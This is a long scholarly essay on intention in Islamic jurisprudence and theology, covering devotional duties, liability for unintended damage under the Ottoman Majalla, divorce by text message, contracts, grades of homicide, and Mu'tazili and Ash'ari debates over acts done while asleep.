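Shi'i jurists divide all duties in a similar way. A person discharges a devotional (*ta'abbudi*) duty, such as prayer, fasting or pilgrimage, only if he does it intending to draw near to God. A non-devotional (*tawassuli*) duty needs only to be fulfilled. WikiShia's *Devotional Obligation* gives the example of burying the dead, which a gravedigger can fulfill while thinking about his wages.

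Sunni writers often use *ta'abbudi* in another sense. Yusof and Karim's *Konsep al-Ta‘ābudiyyah dan Kepentingannya* uses it for a ruling whose reason people cannot discover, such as the one that sets the number of cycles in each prayer. Alms are *ta'abbudi* in the Shi'i sense even though their main purpose is obvious.

Shi'i jurists disagree about where the requirement to seek nearness to God comes from. Al-Akhund al-Khurasani (d. 1911) derived it from reason. If God wants only a certain result, such as a buried body, reason does not require anyone to think of Him. If God also wants the person to draw near to Him through the act, an act without that intention does not achieve what God wanted. This is close to al-Qarafi's rule. Al-Na'ini (d. 1936) and al-Khu'i (d. 1992) both thought the requirement came from God's commands. Al-Khu'i considered it part of the command to perform the act, while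 al-Na'ini considered it a separate command.

Jurists disagree about whether a duty is devotional, and so requires an intention, when God's command does not mention one. According to the contemporary jurist Ja'far Subhani, early scholars treated such a duty as non-devotional unless there was evidence otherwise. They reasoned that God could have said "do this with the intention of nearness" and did not. Al-Khurasani and al-Na'ini treated it as devotional by default. Their side answered that God could not have included the intention in the same command, because a person can intend to obey a command only if it already exists. Al-Ansari (d. 1864) avoided this difficulty by arguing that God could have added a second command requiring the intention, so if there is no second command, the duty is non-devotional. His argument seems sound, provided that all of God's commands have reached the jurists.

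A non-devotional duty needs no thought of God, but it might still matter who does the act and whether he does it freely. Some jurists define a devotional duty by these conditions instead. In this second sense, a duty is devotional if the person must do it himself, by lawful means, and freely and attentively. The two definitions give different answers in some cases:

- Someone who returns a greeting need not intend nearness to God, but he must return it himself.
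- An eldest son must make up the prayers that his dead father missed. Whoever says them must intend nearness to God, but the son may hire another person to do it.

Whether a non-devotional duty allows a substitute depends on the duty. Jurists who require a freely chosen act can argue that a command is meant to get someone to do something, and that it can only get him to do what he is able to choose. But if the command is to have a clean garment for prayer, the garment is clean even if its owner dropped it in a river by accident or a neighbour washed it by mistake. If he washed it with stolen water, it would still be clean, and he would owe the water's owner for what he used.

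A duty can end without anyone fulfilling it. *The Communal Obligation*, from Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, says that when someone rescues a drowning man, the duty lapses for everybody else, because nobody can rescue a man who is already safe. The rescuer earns the reward, and the others have not sinned. If a wave had thrown the man onto the beach, the duty would also have ended, but nobody would have fulfilled it. Similarly, the owner of the garment that fell in the river no longer has to wash it, but it would be odd to say that he had washed it.

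Ghadrdan Gharamaleki (2024), in *The Solution for Efficiency of Connections Without the Intention of Proximity*, reports that the great majority of Shi'i scholars make the reward for a non-devotional act depend on an intention of nearness to God, while a minority do not. On the majority view, a gravedigger who thinks only of his wages fulfills the duty to bury the dead but earns no reward from God.

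### Damage that nobody intended

People can also owe money for things they never chose to do. Under Article 92 of the Majalla, as given in *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English version based on the work of C. A. Hooper, anyone who does an act must make good the loss it causes, even if he did not act intentionally. A person who slips and falls on a neighbour's goods has to pay for them, and so does a person who destroys something believing it is his own. Stanford Law School's *Civil Responsibility* (2018) says the Majalla's general principles had an immense influence on Iraq's law of civil liability.

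The rule also covers children, the insane and sleepers, although a well-known hadith exempts all three from responsibility for what they do. They are not responsible agents at the time. *Al-Taftāzānī’s Discussion on the Nature of Man* (Ramli, 2025) gives intellect and legal capacity as the conditions for responsibility. A child who smashes a neighbour's jar has therefore not sinned.

Jurists make a child pay for breaking another person's jar because they separate God's commands from rules that attach an effect to a cause. A command is addressed to a person who can understand it. Under the second kind of rule, breaking the jar creates a debt just as sunset makes the evening prayer due whether or not anyone is watching the sky. The child can owe that debt because he has the lower grade of legal capacity. Under the Majalla, the money comes out of his own property, and if he has none, the jar's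 owner must wait until the child can pay. His guardian does not have to pay for him.

A sleeper who rolls over and breaks the jar owes its value for the same reason. He could not have known what he was doing, but the owner did nothing wrong either, and one of them has to bear the loss. The Majalla sometimes divides the loss. If a man sits on the hem of another person's robe, and the wearer stands up without noticing and tears it, the man who sat on it pays half. When someone harms a person rather than property, intention matters again because it affects the penalty.

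*In the comparative law the tort liability of persons*, a Turkish study of people who lack discernment, presents their liability as an important contribution of Islamic law that Western law adopted only through a law of 3 January 1968. That law was a French statute on adults with mental disorders, so the date applies to France, not to Western law as a whole.

Under Article 93 of the Majalla, a person who causes a loss indirectly, unlike one who causes it directly, has to pay only if he acted intentionally. In the example attached to Article 90, one man digs a well in the public highway and another makes an animal fall into it. The second man pays, because his own act destroyed the animal.

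If an animal falls by itself into a well that a man dug without permission, he has to pay, though he surely did not dig it to kill livestock. A man who opens a neighbour's stable also has to pay if a horse runs away. "Intentionally" in Article 93 therefore cannot mean that the person wanted the loss. Under a later article, a person who causes a loss is liable if he had no right to do what he did. The man who dug the well would owe nothing if it were on his own land.

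Intention matters more when the act is otherwise lawful. If a hunter's gunshot frightens a horse and it bolts and breaks a leg, he owes nothing unless he fired to frighten it.

### Harm done by animals

Under Article 94, nobody is liable for damage that an animal does of its own accord. Jurists base this on a saying of Muhammad that no compensation is due for an injury caused by a dumb beast. The animal cannot pay because, unlike a child, it cannot own property or owe a debt. Compensation is therefore due only if the law can attribute the damage to a human being.

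An animal's owner has to pay if he sees it eating another person's property and does nothing to stop it, or if he lets loose a bull that gores or a dog that bites after a neighbour has warned him to tie it up. Aydın discusses damage to crops separately from other damage by animals in *İslam ve Roma Hukukunda Hayvanın Verdiği Zarardan Sorumluluk*. Many jurists outside the Hanafi school make the owner pay for crops that his animals eat at night, when he should have penned them in, but not during the day, when the farmer should guard his field.

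A rider is in a different position because he is steering the animal, and his liability depends on what he can control, not on what he wants. If his horse tramples something, the Majalla treats him as having destroyed it himself, and he must pay. On a public road he also pays for blows from its head or front legs, but not for a kick with its hind legs or a swish of its tail. If the horse does not respond to the bit and he cannot hold its head, he owes nothing for the damage it does.

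*In the comparative law the compensation of the animal damages*, another Turkish study, contrasts Islamic law with courts that once put animals on trial, gave them lawyers and punished them severely. It adds that Islamic law limits an owner's liability to compensation. In the Ottoman Empire, however, the sultans' codes also prescribed beatings and fines for owners.

The comparison between animals and people also shows that liability does not depend on having a purpose. A man who rolls over in his sleep and breaks a jar has to pay for it, even though he had no purpose in moving. A cat that steals a fish does have a purpose, but nobody has to pay for the fish unless the cat's owner was at fault.

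### Testing the claim that every act needs an intention

Ibn Rajab reads the hadith to mean that every voluntary act comes with an intention, and islam.wiki prefers this reading. On this reading, the man who jumped into the river had an intention, because he wanted to cool off, and so did the debtor who repaid a loan absent-mindedly. But the law also gives effect to some things that people do without an intention. The sleeper had none, and he still owes the value of the jar.

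The claim could instead mean that an act fulfils God's command only if the person intends it for God. Some Shi'i jurists argued for this when they treated duties as devotional by default, citing both the hadith and the Qur'anic verse that people were commanded only to worship God sincerely (98:5). Their opponents replied that the verse is about worshipping one God and does not cover every command. They added that non-devotional duties outnumber devotional ones, so the rule would have more exceptions than cases where it applied. This is a strong objection, because it would be strange to word a rule for a minority of duties as if it covered all of them.

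The claim is much more plausible if it is only about reward. Most jurists accept that a man gets no reward from God for repaying a debt or feeding his children unless he does it to please God. Even without that intention, his creditor and his children have no reason to object, because they have received what he owed them.

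## How courts treat intention in divorce, contracts and killing

A wife has good reason to ask about intention when her husband says he was only joking about divorcing her, and so does the family of a man killed by a blow with a club. A judge cannot observe the husband's or the killer's intention directly, so he relies on evidence. Under Article 68 of the Majalla, as translated in *Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence*, "the proof of a thing stands in the place of such thing" where the truth is hard to discover. The proof may be a word, a payment or a weapon, and jurists disagree about how far someone may contradict it afterwards.

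### Divorce

A Muslim husband can end his marriage by saying so. Jurists divide the words he might use into explicit (*sarih*) and indirect (*kinaya*) ones. In *Divorce through WhatsApp*, a Malaysian fatwa (a jurist's answer to a question), the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office lists three explicit expressions, for divorcing, separating and letting go. It quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Bajuri, who held that explicit words need no intention because they cannot mean anything but divorce. Indirect words can have other meanings, so they count as a divorce only if the husband intended one. For example, a husband who says "Go back to your family" might only want to end an argument.

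A husband who divorces his wife in explicit words is bound by them even if he says he was joking. Muhammad named three matters that are serious even when done in jest: marriage, divorce, and taking back a wife after a divorce that is not yet final. Al-Tirmidhi (d. 892) graded this hadith as good but unusual in its transmission and, according to Hadith Unlocked's *Ṭalāq (Divorce) and Cursing*, added that scholars act on it. The twentieth-century critic al-Albani graded it weak in one collection and good in another, according to Sunnah.com. The rule still makes practical sense, because if joking were a defence, any husband who regretted a divorce could claim it, and his wife would never know whether she was free to marry someone else.

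A man who pronounces divorce as a joke has still chosen his words and knows what they mean, but he does not want their legal effect. A man who says "you are divorced" in his sleep has not chosen his words, and his marriage continues. Slips of the tongue fall in between. Hanafis generally have the judge enforce a divorce spoken by mistake, because he cannot tell a real slip from an invented one, though many of them add that the couple are still married in God's eyes.

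Hanafis also enforce a divorce that a man pronounces under threat. Ahmad (2020), in *The Art and Science of Keeping the Peace*, explains that they presume people enter and leave contracts voluntarily and are slow to undo an act that looks valid. He thinks this protects stable social relations. It may, but the husband didn't want the divorce, and everyone may know it.

The schools also disagree about written divorce. Hanafis distinguish formal from informal writing. According to Darul Iftaa's *Divorce by Text Messaging and Email*, a man who writes "I divorce" on a wall has divorced his wife only if he meant to. If he addresses the words to her, as in a letter or a text message to her phone, the divorce takes effect whatever he meant. Unlike a spoken divorce, a written one does not count if he writes it under threat and says nothing aloud.

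Most other jurists treat all writing as indirect. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223), quoted in IslamQA's *Divorce in Writing*, pointed out that a man who writes "you are divorced" might be testing his pen, practising his handwriting or trying to upset his wife. The Malaysian fatwa takes the same position, citing Egypt's fatwa office for the view that a text message is news that may or may not be true, so the husband has to say what he meant by it. Mathee reports in *The Moral and Legal Dimensions of Talaq (Divorce) by SMS* that Shi'i jurists of the Ja'fari school accept a written divorce only from a man who cannot speak.

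The same message can therefore count as a divorce under one ruling but not another. A woman told a Hanafi fatwa service that her husband had typed "I divorce you" three times on WhatsApp without meaning it. Mangera-Badat, in *Divorce Over WhatsApp Text*, gave the default Hanafi ruling that this makes three divorces, after which he can't simply take her back. Under the rule in Islamweb's *Divorce Issued Through Written Messages and Voice Recordings*, he would not have divorced her. If he had meant to, the three messages would count as one divorce unless he specifically intended three.

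Courts have also disagreed about whether a husband can divorce his wife by text message. Pinsent Masons' *Divorce by text message in Malaysia* reports that a Malaysian court upheld a divorce by a text reading "If you do not leave your parents' house, you'll be divorced", because intent in a text is as good as intent in a letter. Dubai courts have accepted such divorces since 2001, when a husband texted his wife, "Why are you late? You are divorced". Courts in Singapore have rejected them.

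### A message that sends itself

Suppose a husband types "you are divorced" to his wife on Monday and sets his phone to send it on Friday. Under the Hanafi rule that Darul Iftaa describes, the divorce takes effect as soon as he finishes writing, so she is divorced on Monday without knowing it. If he had written "when this message reaches you, you are divorced", the divorce would take effect when the message arrived on Friday, even if she never opened it. In another Hanafi answer, *Does Divorce through Text Message Occur When it is Written or Sent/Received?*, Ali says the divorce takes effect when the message is sent. Ibn Qudama would ask what the husband meant by the words, and IslamQA looks to his intention when he wrote them.

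The husband supplied the words and, where the rule requires it, the intention. The phone at most sets the date, and none of these jurists requires it to have an intention of its own.

The case is harder if a technical fault repeats the text. Ali says that each time a husband sends the text counts as a separate divorce. Read literally, his answer would make the divorce final if the network repeated one message three times. But Darul Iftaa requires the husband to have written the message himself or ordered someone else to write it, and does not count one that another person sends from his phone. For the same reason, a Hanafi could reasonably discount the repeats, along with any message that software wrote and sent without being asked.

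Mathee objects to divorce by text altogether because a wife can recognise her husband's handwriting, but typed characters look the same whoever sends them. He also suggests that words on a phone screen resemble writing on water, which Hanafis ignore because it leaves no trace. The comparison was weak even for early phones, since they stored messages. His point about handwriting is better, though it concerns who wrote the message rather than what the writer meant. If a husband denies writing the message, Darul Iftaa accepts his denial unless there is proof against him.

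### Words and purposes in contracts

Article 3 of the Majalla says that in contracts "effect is given to intention and meaning and not to words and phrases". Its example is a sale in which the seller keeps the right to take the property back. Suppose a man who needs cash sells his house for 1,000 dirhams and can have it back when he returns the money. The parties call this a sale, but the Majalla treats it as a pledge, so the buyer is in effect a lender holding the house as security. The code also says that the people of Bukhara began using these sales when they had fallen badly into debt.

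Al-Shafi'i seems to have held the opposite. *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation*, a study of Islamic finance in Malaysia, quotes his statement in *al-Umm* that only a contract's own terms can nullify it. If a man buys a sword intending to kill with it, the intention is wrong, but the sale stands. Al-Shafi'i thought the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and the general principles of Islam all gave contracts effect according to their visible content.

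The two positions are closer than they look, because they are partly about different questions. The seller and buyer of the house both know that they are arranging a loan, so under Article 3 a judge goes by the transaction they both intend rather than its label. The man buying the sword really is buying a sword, and his plan to kill is a motive that the seller may know nothing about. Chafik Chehata, a modern scholar of Hanafi contracts, found that the school, on which the Majalla is based, gave motive so little weight that a sale was valid even if it served an illegal end. The Majalla also limits what a judge may read into a contract. He must take words literally (Article 12) and ignore inferences that contradict obvious facts (Article 13).

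Jurists test the role of motive with the sale of grapes to a winemaker. Growing and selling grapes is lawful, but making wine is not. According to the modern Syrian scholar Wahba al-Zuhayli, Hanafis and Shafi'is would let the sale stand unless the contract itself mentioned wine, though the buyer would still be sinning. Malikis and Hanbalis would void the sale if the farmer knew what the buyer planned or had strong evidence of it, and would otherwise enforce it.

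Even the schools that care most about motive do not void a sale for a purpose that only the buyer could have known. The schools differ in the evidence they admit. A Shafi'i judge reads the contract, while a Hanbali judge may also consider that the buyer owns a wine press and buys the whole grape harvest every year. The Hanbali approach is harder to evade, but it leaves a farmer less sure whether his sale will be upheld.

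Modern banks have a large stake in this dispute. In *bay' al-'ina*, one person sells another an object on credit for, say, 110 dirhams and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash. The second person has in effect borrowed 100 dirhams and owes 110, which closely resembles the interest that Islamic law forbids. Both sales are valid if judged by their terms, but together they are a loan if judged by what the parties wanted. Malaysia's central bank has a Shari'a Advisory Council, established in 1997, that sets uniform standards for such contracts, and *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation* argues that the state's wish for certainty has displaced the older ways of looking for intention. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, Saad (2025), in *The Principle of Interpreting Contracts According to Intention*, finds that judges can use the maxim about intentions to interpret contracts under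 the new civil code, and recommends it for establishing what the parties really wanted.

### Exchange by conduct

People often buy things without speaking, as when a customer puts a coin on the counter, picks up a loaf and leaves. Jurists call this *mu'atah*, exchange by conduct. Many early Shafi'is rejected it because a sale requires consent, which is hidden, and they wanted words to show it. Al-Nawawi, himself a Shafi'i, accepted it wherever people customarily regard such an exchange as a sale. His view is more practical and still relies on an outward sign, since handing over money for bread shows consent about as clearly as saying "I'll take it". According to *Intention to Be Bound and Cause*, Qatar's civil code similarly allows payment or other conduct to show that a person means to be bound.

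Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, treat buying from a vending machine, with no shopkeeper present, as a modern case of *mu'atah*, a sale made without spoken words. They extend the idea to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. They argue that the parties make their offer and acceptance when they agree to use the program. They do not think this argument settles the question when an AI system negotiates the terms itself.

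When the owner of a vending machine stocks it, sets the price and leaves it where people can use it, he consents in advance to sell to anyone who pays. He can therefore sell a drink while he is asleep. If the machine jams and drops two cans for the price of one, the customer would struggle to argue that the owner had sold him the second, even though the machine delivered both in the same way. The owner consented to sell only one can per payment.

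### The weapon as evidence

In December 1579 a court in Üsküdar, across the Bosphorus from old Istanbul, heard about a killing in a stable. A falconer named Satılmış confessed that he and a man named Ali had traded insults, that the fight had become serious, and that he had fatally stabbed Ali in the chest. The court's record, translated in Toft's *Revaluing the Price of Blood* (2020), doesn't mention whether Satılmış wanted Ali to die. A Hanafi judge would hardly have needed to ask, because he could infer intent from the use of a knife.

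The Ottoman judge Damad Efendi (d. 1667) defined intentional killing as "seeking to strike someone with a deadly weapon". In such cases, the victim's heirs may demand requital (*qisas*), which is the killer's death, or they may accept money or forgive him instead. Damad Efendi wrote that a judge can establish the intention only from a clear sign, which is the weapon.

Abu Hanifa defined a deadly weapon as one that could cut a body apart, such as a sword, a dagger, or a sharpened stone, piece of wood or cane. He also counted fire, because it breaks up the body. If the killer deliberately struck his victim with anything else, the killing is quasi-intentional. The heirs cannot demand his death, but he must perform an expiation and cannot inherit from the victim. Thomas Hughes's nineteenth-century *Dictionary of Islam*, which Informed Comment reproduces, gives the hadith behind this view, which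 says that killing with a rod or stick is not murder and that the compensation is a hundred camels, payable within three years.

Abu Hanifa's pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani disagreed with him and judged intention by whether the object used ordinarily causes death. If a man drops a heavy stone on a sleeping enemy, they would call the killing intentional, though Abu Hanifa would not, because the stone will kill as surely as a knife. The pupils' test is closer to what most people mean by intending to kill, and it stops a murderer from escaping execution by choosing a blunt object. But it leaves judges with borderline cases, such as a small wooden stick.

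One advantage of Abu Hanifa's test is that two judges looking at the same object will usually agree. It also spares the killer's life when his intention is in doubt, which matters because a mistaken execution cannot be undone. Ahmad notes that Hanafi law often seems to let off people who ought to answer for what they did, and that editors of an early modern encyclopedia of liability noticed this too. Toft partly answers the complaint by arguing that jurists left the ruler free to punish offenders who escaped a private claim.

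A killing is accidental if the killer aimed at a lawful target. A hunter may shoot a man he mistakes for a deer, which is an error of the mind. He may also shoot at a real deer and hit a man behind it, which is an error in the act. Later Hanafis added killings in which the killer aimed at nothing, as when a sleeper rolls over and smothers someone. They also made a separate grade for deaths caused indirectly, for instance by digging a well in the road.

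Shi'i jurists define the categories of killing slightly differently. WikiShia's *Semi-intentional Murder* defines a quasi-intentional killing as one caused by a deliberate act that isn't usually lethal, done without intent to kill. The standard example is a doctor whose treatment kills the patient.

### Expiation for an accident

A hunter who kills someone by accident has not committed murder, but the Qur'an (4:92) still requires him to free a believing slave and to compensate the victim's family unless they forgo it. If he cannot free a slave, he must fast for two consecutive months. The compensation is easy to explain because the family has lost someone. But freeing the slave or fasting is an expiation owed to God, and it is strange that he should owe one for something he did not mean to do.

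One explanation for the expiation is that the hunter was careless and should have looked before he shot. This fits the hunter better than the sleeper, whom Hanafis treat the same way. Another is that the expiation marks the value of the life he took, without implying that he sinned. Jurists also disagree about deliberate murder. Al-Shafi'i required expiation for it, but Abu Hanifa did not, and Hanafis usually explain that the sin is too grave for a penance to cover. Under Hanafi law, then, an accidental killer must fast for two months and a murderer need not, so expiation is a poor measure of how guilty a killer's intention was.

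### Does the weapon stand for a guilty mind?

Rudolph Peters, a historian of Islamic criminal law, compares *qasd* in these rules to *mens rea*, the guilty mind that a common-law court must find before it punishes a crime. Toft thinks the comparison is misleading. The Hanafi definition depends on whether a man sought to strike, not whether he sought to kill. Toft suspects that a court would find an intentional killing even if somebody playfully swung a sword at a friend, expecting him to parry, and killed him. He argues that the grades of homicide measure how directly an act caused the death.

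Toft is right that seeking to strike and seeking to kill are different, and he admits that he has found no jurist who states his theory. The theory fits the man who digs a well, whose act is far removed from the death, better than it fits the hunter. When a hunter shoots a man he took for a deer, the bullet travels just as directly as one he aims at an enemy, and the weapon is the same. The only difference is what he thought he was shooting at, and that decides whether the victim's heirs can demand the hunter's death.

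Coercion raises the same issue. Ahmad reports that in Hanafi law, a man who kills because someone has threatened his life is not punished for murder, but the person who threatened him is. The killer still bears the sin, because his heart agreed to the killing. He caused the death as directly as any murderer, so causation alone can't explain why the court spares him that punishment.

### Powers on the medieval law books

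Powers's *Intent in Islamic Law* compares four areas of medieval Sunni law: ritual, commerce, the family and crime. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between an intention formed before acting and the intention present in the action itself. Powers argues that jurists require the first kind in ritual, because a worshipper follows movements that others laid down and must still will them as his own. In contracts, he found that some jurists considered only the spoken formula, while others also considered the parties' sincerity. In family law, intention matters mainly for divorce. It has no role in inheritance, since heirs receive their shares whatever anyone intended. In criminal law, intention determines how serious the offence is, but judges infer it from evidence such as the means used and the context.

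Powers concluded that it was too early for a single theory of intention in Islamic law. Another review of the book, from 2007, says that the same jurist may use different words for the intention to pray and the intention behind a killing, and that opinions vary even within a school of law.

Yahia was disappointed that Powers stopped there. He complained that Powers relied mostly on teaching manuals and left out Shi'i law. He also thought Powers's account of intention as an initial decision missed the sustained attention that prayer requires. His most damaging criticism was that Powers read no books of legal theory or legal maxims. Books of maxims such as al-Suyuti's connect rules from different branches of law, so Powers may have missed a general theory partly because he did not look where jurists would have put one. Yahia also faulted him for ignoring al-Shafi'i's discussion of the outward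 and inward sides of legal rulings, which bears directly on what a judge can know.

Powers borrows a useful idea from the anthropologist Brinkley Messick, that jurists treated words and deeds as indirect evidence of a person's inner state. On this view, a judge who looks only at the weapon does so to learn about the killer's state of mind. Damad Efendi's definition of intentional killing supports this, because it assumes that the killer is awake and a responsible agent. Someone who rolled over in his sleep with a sharp knife in his hand and killed a person would not count as an intentional killer.

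The rule on jest is the best evidence against this view, because it makes a divorce valid even if everyone knows that the husband did not want one. But the rule still requires that he chose to say the words. The law can therefore require a person who acted without requiring that he wanted the result. If a blade in a factory machine killed a worker, a Hanafi judge could not infer intention from its sharpness until he had found somebody who aimed it.

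## Whether an act without intention can be good or evil

A sleeper who rolls over and breaks a jar owes its value, but it is less clear whether he has done anything wrong. Muhammad named three people from whom God lifts the pen that records deeds for the Last Judgement: a sleeper until he wakes, a boy until he reaches puberty, and an insane person until he regains his reason. HadeethEnc, an online collection of translated hadiths, gives the saying on the authority of Muhammad's cousin 'Ali and explains that everyone except these three is accountable.

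Muhammad's saying that three kinds of people, sleepers, children and the insane, are not held accountable for their acts appears in *Sunan Abi Dawud 4398*, in a version from his wife 'A'isha. Abu Dawud put it in a chapter on insane people who steal or commit other crimes that carry a fixed punishment. He also records how 'Ali used the saying after the caliph 'Umar sentenced an insane woman to death for adultery. In the version on iHadis, 'Ali asks 'Umar whether he remembers what Muhammad said about the three, and the woman goes free.

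The Qur'an makes a similar allowance in 33:5, which tells Muslims to name adopted sons after their real fathers but adds that they are not to blame for a mistake, only for what their hearts intend.

These texts could mean that what a sleeper does has no moral value, or that the act is as bad as it would be if he were awake but God does not hold it against him. The verse slightly supports the second reading, since someone who gives a boy the wrong father's name by mistake has still got something wrong. The hadith also cannot mean that nothing a child does counts, because when a woman held up a small boy and asked whether he could make the pilgrimage, Muhammad said yes, and that she would have a reward. But these are only hints, and Muslim theologians argued about the question on other grounds.

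### 'Abd al-Jabbar and the sleeper

The Mu'tazilis, a school of theologians that began in Basra in the eighth century, reasoned from God's justice. They argued that if God rewards and punishes people for what they do, people must produce their own acts and be able to do otherwise. One of their greatest scholars was 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), who taught in the Persian city of Rayy and is the subject of Saleh (1992), *The Problem of Evil in Islamic Theology*. His ethics survives mainly in the *Mughni*, a work in twenty parts, fourteen of which have been found.

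'Abd al-Jabbar described the responsible agent as "capable, knowledgeable, cognizant, living, and willing". The translation comes from *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article that uses Mu'tazili ideas to argue that present AI systems are not agents. The agent must be alive because only a living thing can have the power to act, and he needs that power because God does not command people to do what they cannot do. He must also know his duty and how to carry it out, and he needs a will to make the act happen in one way rather than another. A sleeper is alive and, on 'Abd al-Jabbar's view, keeps his power to act, but he does not know what he is doing, and neither does an infant, even when awake.

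These conditions determine who can have obligations, but not what makes an act evil. 'Abd al-Jabbar used a definition from Abu Hashim (d. 933), an earlier master of his school, who said that an evil act is one that deserves blame when taken in isolation. By this definition, nothing a sleeper does seems to be evil, since nobody should blame him for it. 'Abd al-Jabbar added a qualification to avoid that result, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.1.1, Intrinsic Value*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher John Hare. An act can be wrong even though nobody is to blame for it, if it would deserve blame under certain conditions, such as the person being awake.

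Suppose a sleeping man turns over and touches nobody. He would deserve no blame if he did this while awake, so he has done nothing evil. If he rolls onto an infant and smothers it, he has done something evil, though he is still not to blame.

'Abd al-Jabbar also argued at length that neither the kind of act nor the doer's status makes an act evil. Causing pain is evil in some cases but not in others, such as when a person deserves the pain or gains more from it than he suffers. If the doer's status made an act evil, injustice would not be evil when a prophet committed it.

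Nor does the doer's will make an act evil. As Saleh reports the argument, an injury is unjust if the victim did not deserve it and it neither brings a benefit nor prevents another harm. If the will made it evil, people could not recognise the injustice without knowing whether someone had willed it. This is a good point, because anyone who finds the smothered infant can see that it did not deserve to die. He added that if the will made acts evil, the same acts could be good whenever they happened involuntarily. That is less persuasive, since an opponent could call involuntary acts neutral.

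He gave knowledge a different role, as a condition for blaming the doer. A person can use what he knows to avoid doing evil, and someone who cannot know is no more able to avoid it than someone acting under constraint. The lack of knowledge does not change the act itself.

'Abd al-Jabbar's branch of the school even counted the sleeper as the author of his movements. They thought the power to act was enough to make an act one's own, and they said that a sleeper moves his arm without any motive. 'Abd al-Jabbar's pupil Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044) disagreed. He argued that the power to act makes moving and lying still equally possible, so a person must have a motive to do one rather than the other. Just as someone who knows how to sew cannot do it without a needle, someone who has the power to act cannot use it without a motive. He thought that sleepers do have motives, which belong to their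 dreams, and that they may forget them on waking.

This is convincing for a man who kicks because he dreams that a dog is chasing him, but less so for a man who merely turns over in his sleep. If the dreamer kicks his wife, he has a motive for moving his leg, but he intends only to get away from the dog, not to hurt her. Abu al-Husayn's theory therefore gives no more reason to blame him than 'Abd al-Jabbar's does.

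### One prostration, two acts

'Abd al-Jabbar would not call any kind of bodily movement good or evil in itself, because the value of an act depends on the way (*wajh*) in which it occurs. A man who kneels and puts his forehead on the ground to worship God is doing what Muslims do in every prayer, but if he makes the same movement to worship an idol, he commits one of the gravest sins in Islam. Moral Apologetics also uses bowing in prayer to explain this distinction.

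The example seems to conflict with 'Abd al-Jabbar's denial that the will makes an act evil, because the two prostrations differ only in what the man intends. 'Abd al-Jabbar can answer that the intention determines what the man is doing, which is treating an idol as a god, and that doing this is evil for a further reason. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.3, "Revelation and Reason"* lists ingratitude to a benefactor among the wrongs that, in 'Abd al-Jabbar's view, every sane adult recognises without revelation. A man who gives an idol the worship he owes to God is ungrateful in this way.

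The Qur'an (41:37) forbids the act of prostrating to the sun and the moon, not just revering them in one's heart. This counts against the view that the prostration is innocent both times and that only the wish to honour the idol is evil. That view would also have the odd implication that writing a threatening letter is innocent and only the wish to frighten someone is wrong.

Suppose a man drops a coin in front of an idol and puts his head to the floor to look for it. He has not worshipped the idol, so he has committed no idolatry for God to excuse. But when a sleeper smothers an infant, the infant is dead whatever he intended, so there is something for God to excuse.

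Some acts are evil because of what they do to somebody, and these can occur without an intention. Others, such as idolatry and lying, are evil because of what the doer means by them, so they require one. A man who mutters in his sleep that a bridge is safe has not lied, even if someone believes him, crosses it and drowns. The drowning is still a harm, even though he intended nothing.

### God's command and acquired acts

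Ash'aris, who follow the school founded by al-Ash'ari (d. 935), hold that an act is good only because God commends it and evil only because He condemns it, and that people learn which from revelation. Al-Ghazali, an Ash'ari, defined a ruling as God's address and held that God's rulings apply only to acts that a person can perform, can tell apart from other acts, and knows to be the subject of a command. The sleeper can do none of these things. On this view, the smothering has no moral value, rather than being an evil act that God excuses, because God has addressed no command to anyone about it.

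'Abd al-Jabbar raised several objections to defining evil as what God forbids. One is that gratitude and justice would become evil if God forbade them, which he thought absurd. Another is that people would need to know about the prohibition before they could know that lying was wrong. An Ash'ari can reply that a person may know that lying is wrong without knowing what makes it wrong, just as he may know that something exists without knowing who made it.

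The objection about God's own acts is harder to answer. Nobody commands God, so His acts cannot be good in the sense of obeying a command. If they are good for some other reason, then some goodness does not depend on commands, and 'Abd al-Jabbar saw no reason to deny that kind of goodness to human acts. His opponents appealed to God's position as Lord of the universe. He replied that, on that view, God could punish the prophets and reward the Pharaohs, and people would have no assurance that He had not done so.

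In the exchange above, both the Mu'tazilis and the Ash'aris offer reasons, and the Ash'aris use theirs to argue that reason cannot discover moral values unaided. This supports Bouhafa (2021), who in *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam* criticises earlier historians for contrasting rational Mu'tazilis with literal-minded Ash'aris.

Ash'aris also hold that God creates everything, including human acts, so they could not agree with the Mu'tazilis that people answer for their acts because they bring them into existence. Al-Ash'ari instead distinguished trembling from walking. A man with a fever trembles whether he wants to or not, but he walks because he wants to. God creates both movements, but when the man walks, God also creates in him a power over that movement. Al-Ash'ari said that the man then "acquires" the act (*kasb*), and that people are responsible only for the acts they acquire.

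According to al-Ash'ari, the walker could not have done otherwise. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke later gave an example that makes this easier to accept. A man stays in a room because he likes the company, unaware that the door is locked. He cannot leave, but he stays willingly. Al-Ash'ari seems to have thought that acting willingly was enough for responsibility. By this test the sleeper is closer to the man with the fever, since neither wants the movement his body makes.

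Al-Baqillani (d. 1013), a leading later member of the school, preferred to speak of choice rather than will. A person acquires his acts of will too, so if every acquired act needed an act of will, that act of will would need another before it, and so on without end. He also looked for something in the act that belongs to the human being. In one proposal, the person's power gives the act an attribute to which God's commands, praise and blame apply. In the later theologian al-Shahrastani's (d. 1153) account of this proposal, God creates the movement, while the person determines whether it is sitting down, standing up or praying, but al-Shahrastani was probably adapting al-Baqillani's view rather than reporting it accurately.

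Al-Shahrastani's version fits the prostration well. God creates the lowering of the head to the ground, and the man makes it worship of God or of an idol. If he falls asleep and his head drops, God has created a similar movement, but the man has not made it worship. Other Ash'aris would not have accepted this much human influence. Al-Amidi, who wrote in the thirteenth century, said that the power God creates in people has no real effect on their acts. On that view, it is hard to see what the idol-worshipper contributes beyond wanting what happens.

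The two schools also have to explain why it was right for the angels to bow down before Adam when God told them to (Qur'an 2:34). An Ash'ari can say that the command made it right. 'Abd al-Jabbar would have to find a difference in the way the act occurred, and he could point to the view of most commentators that the angels were showing Adam respect, not worshipping him.

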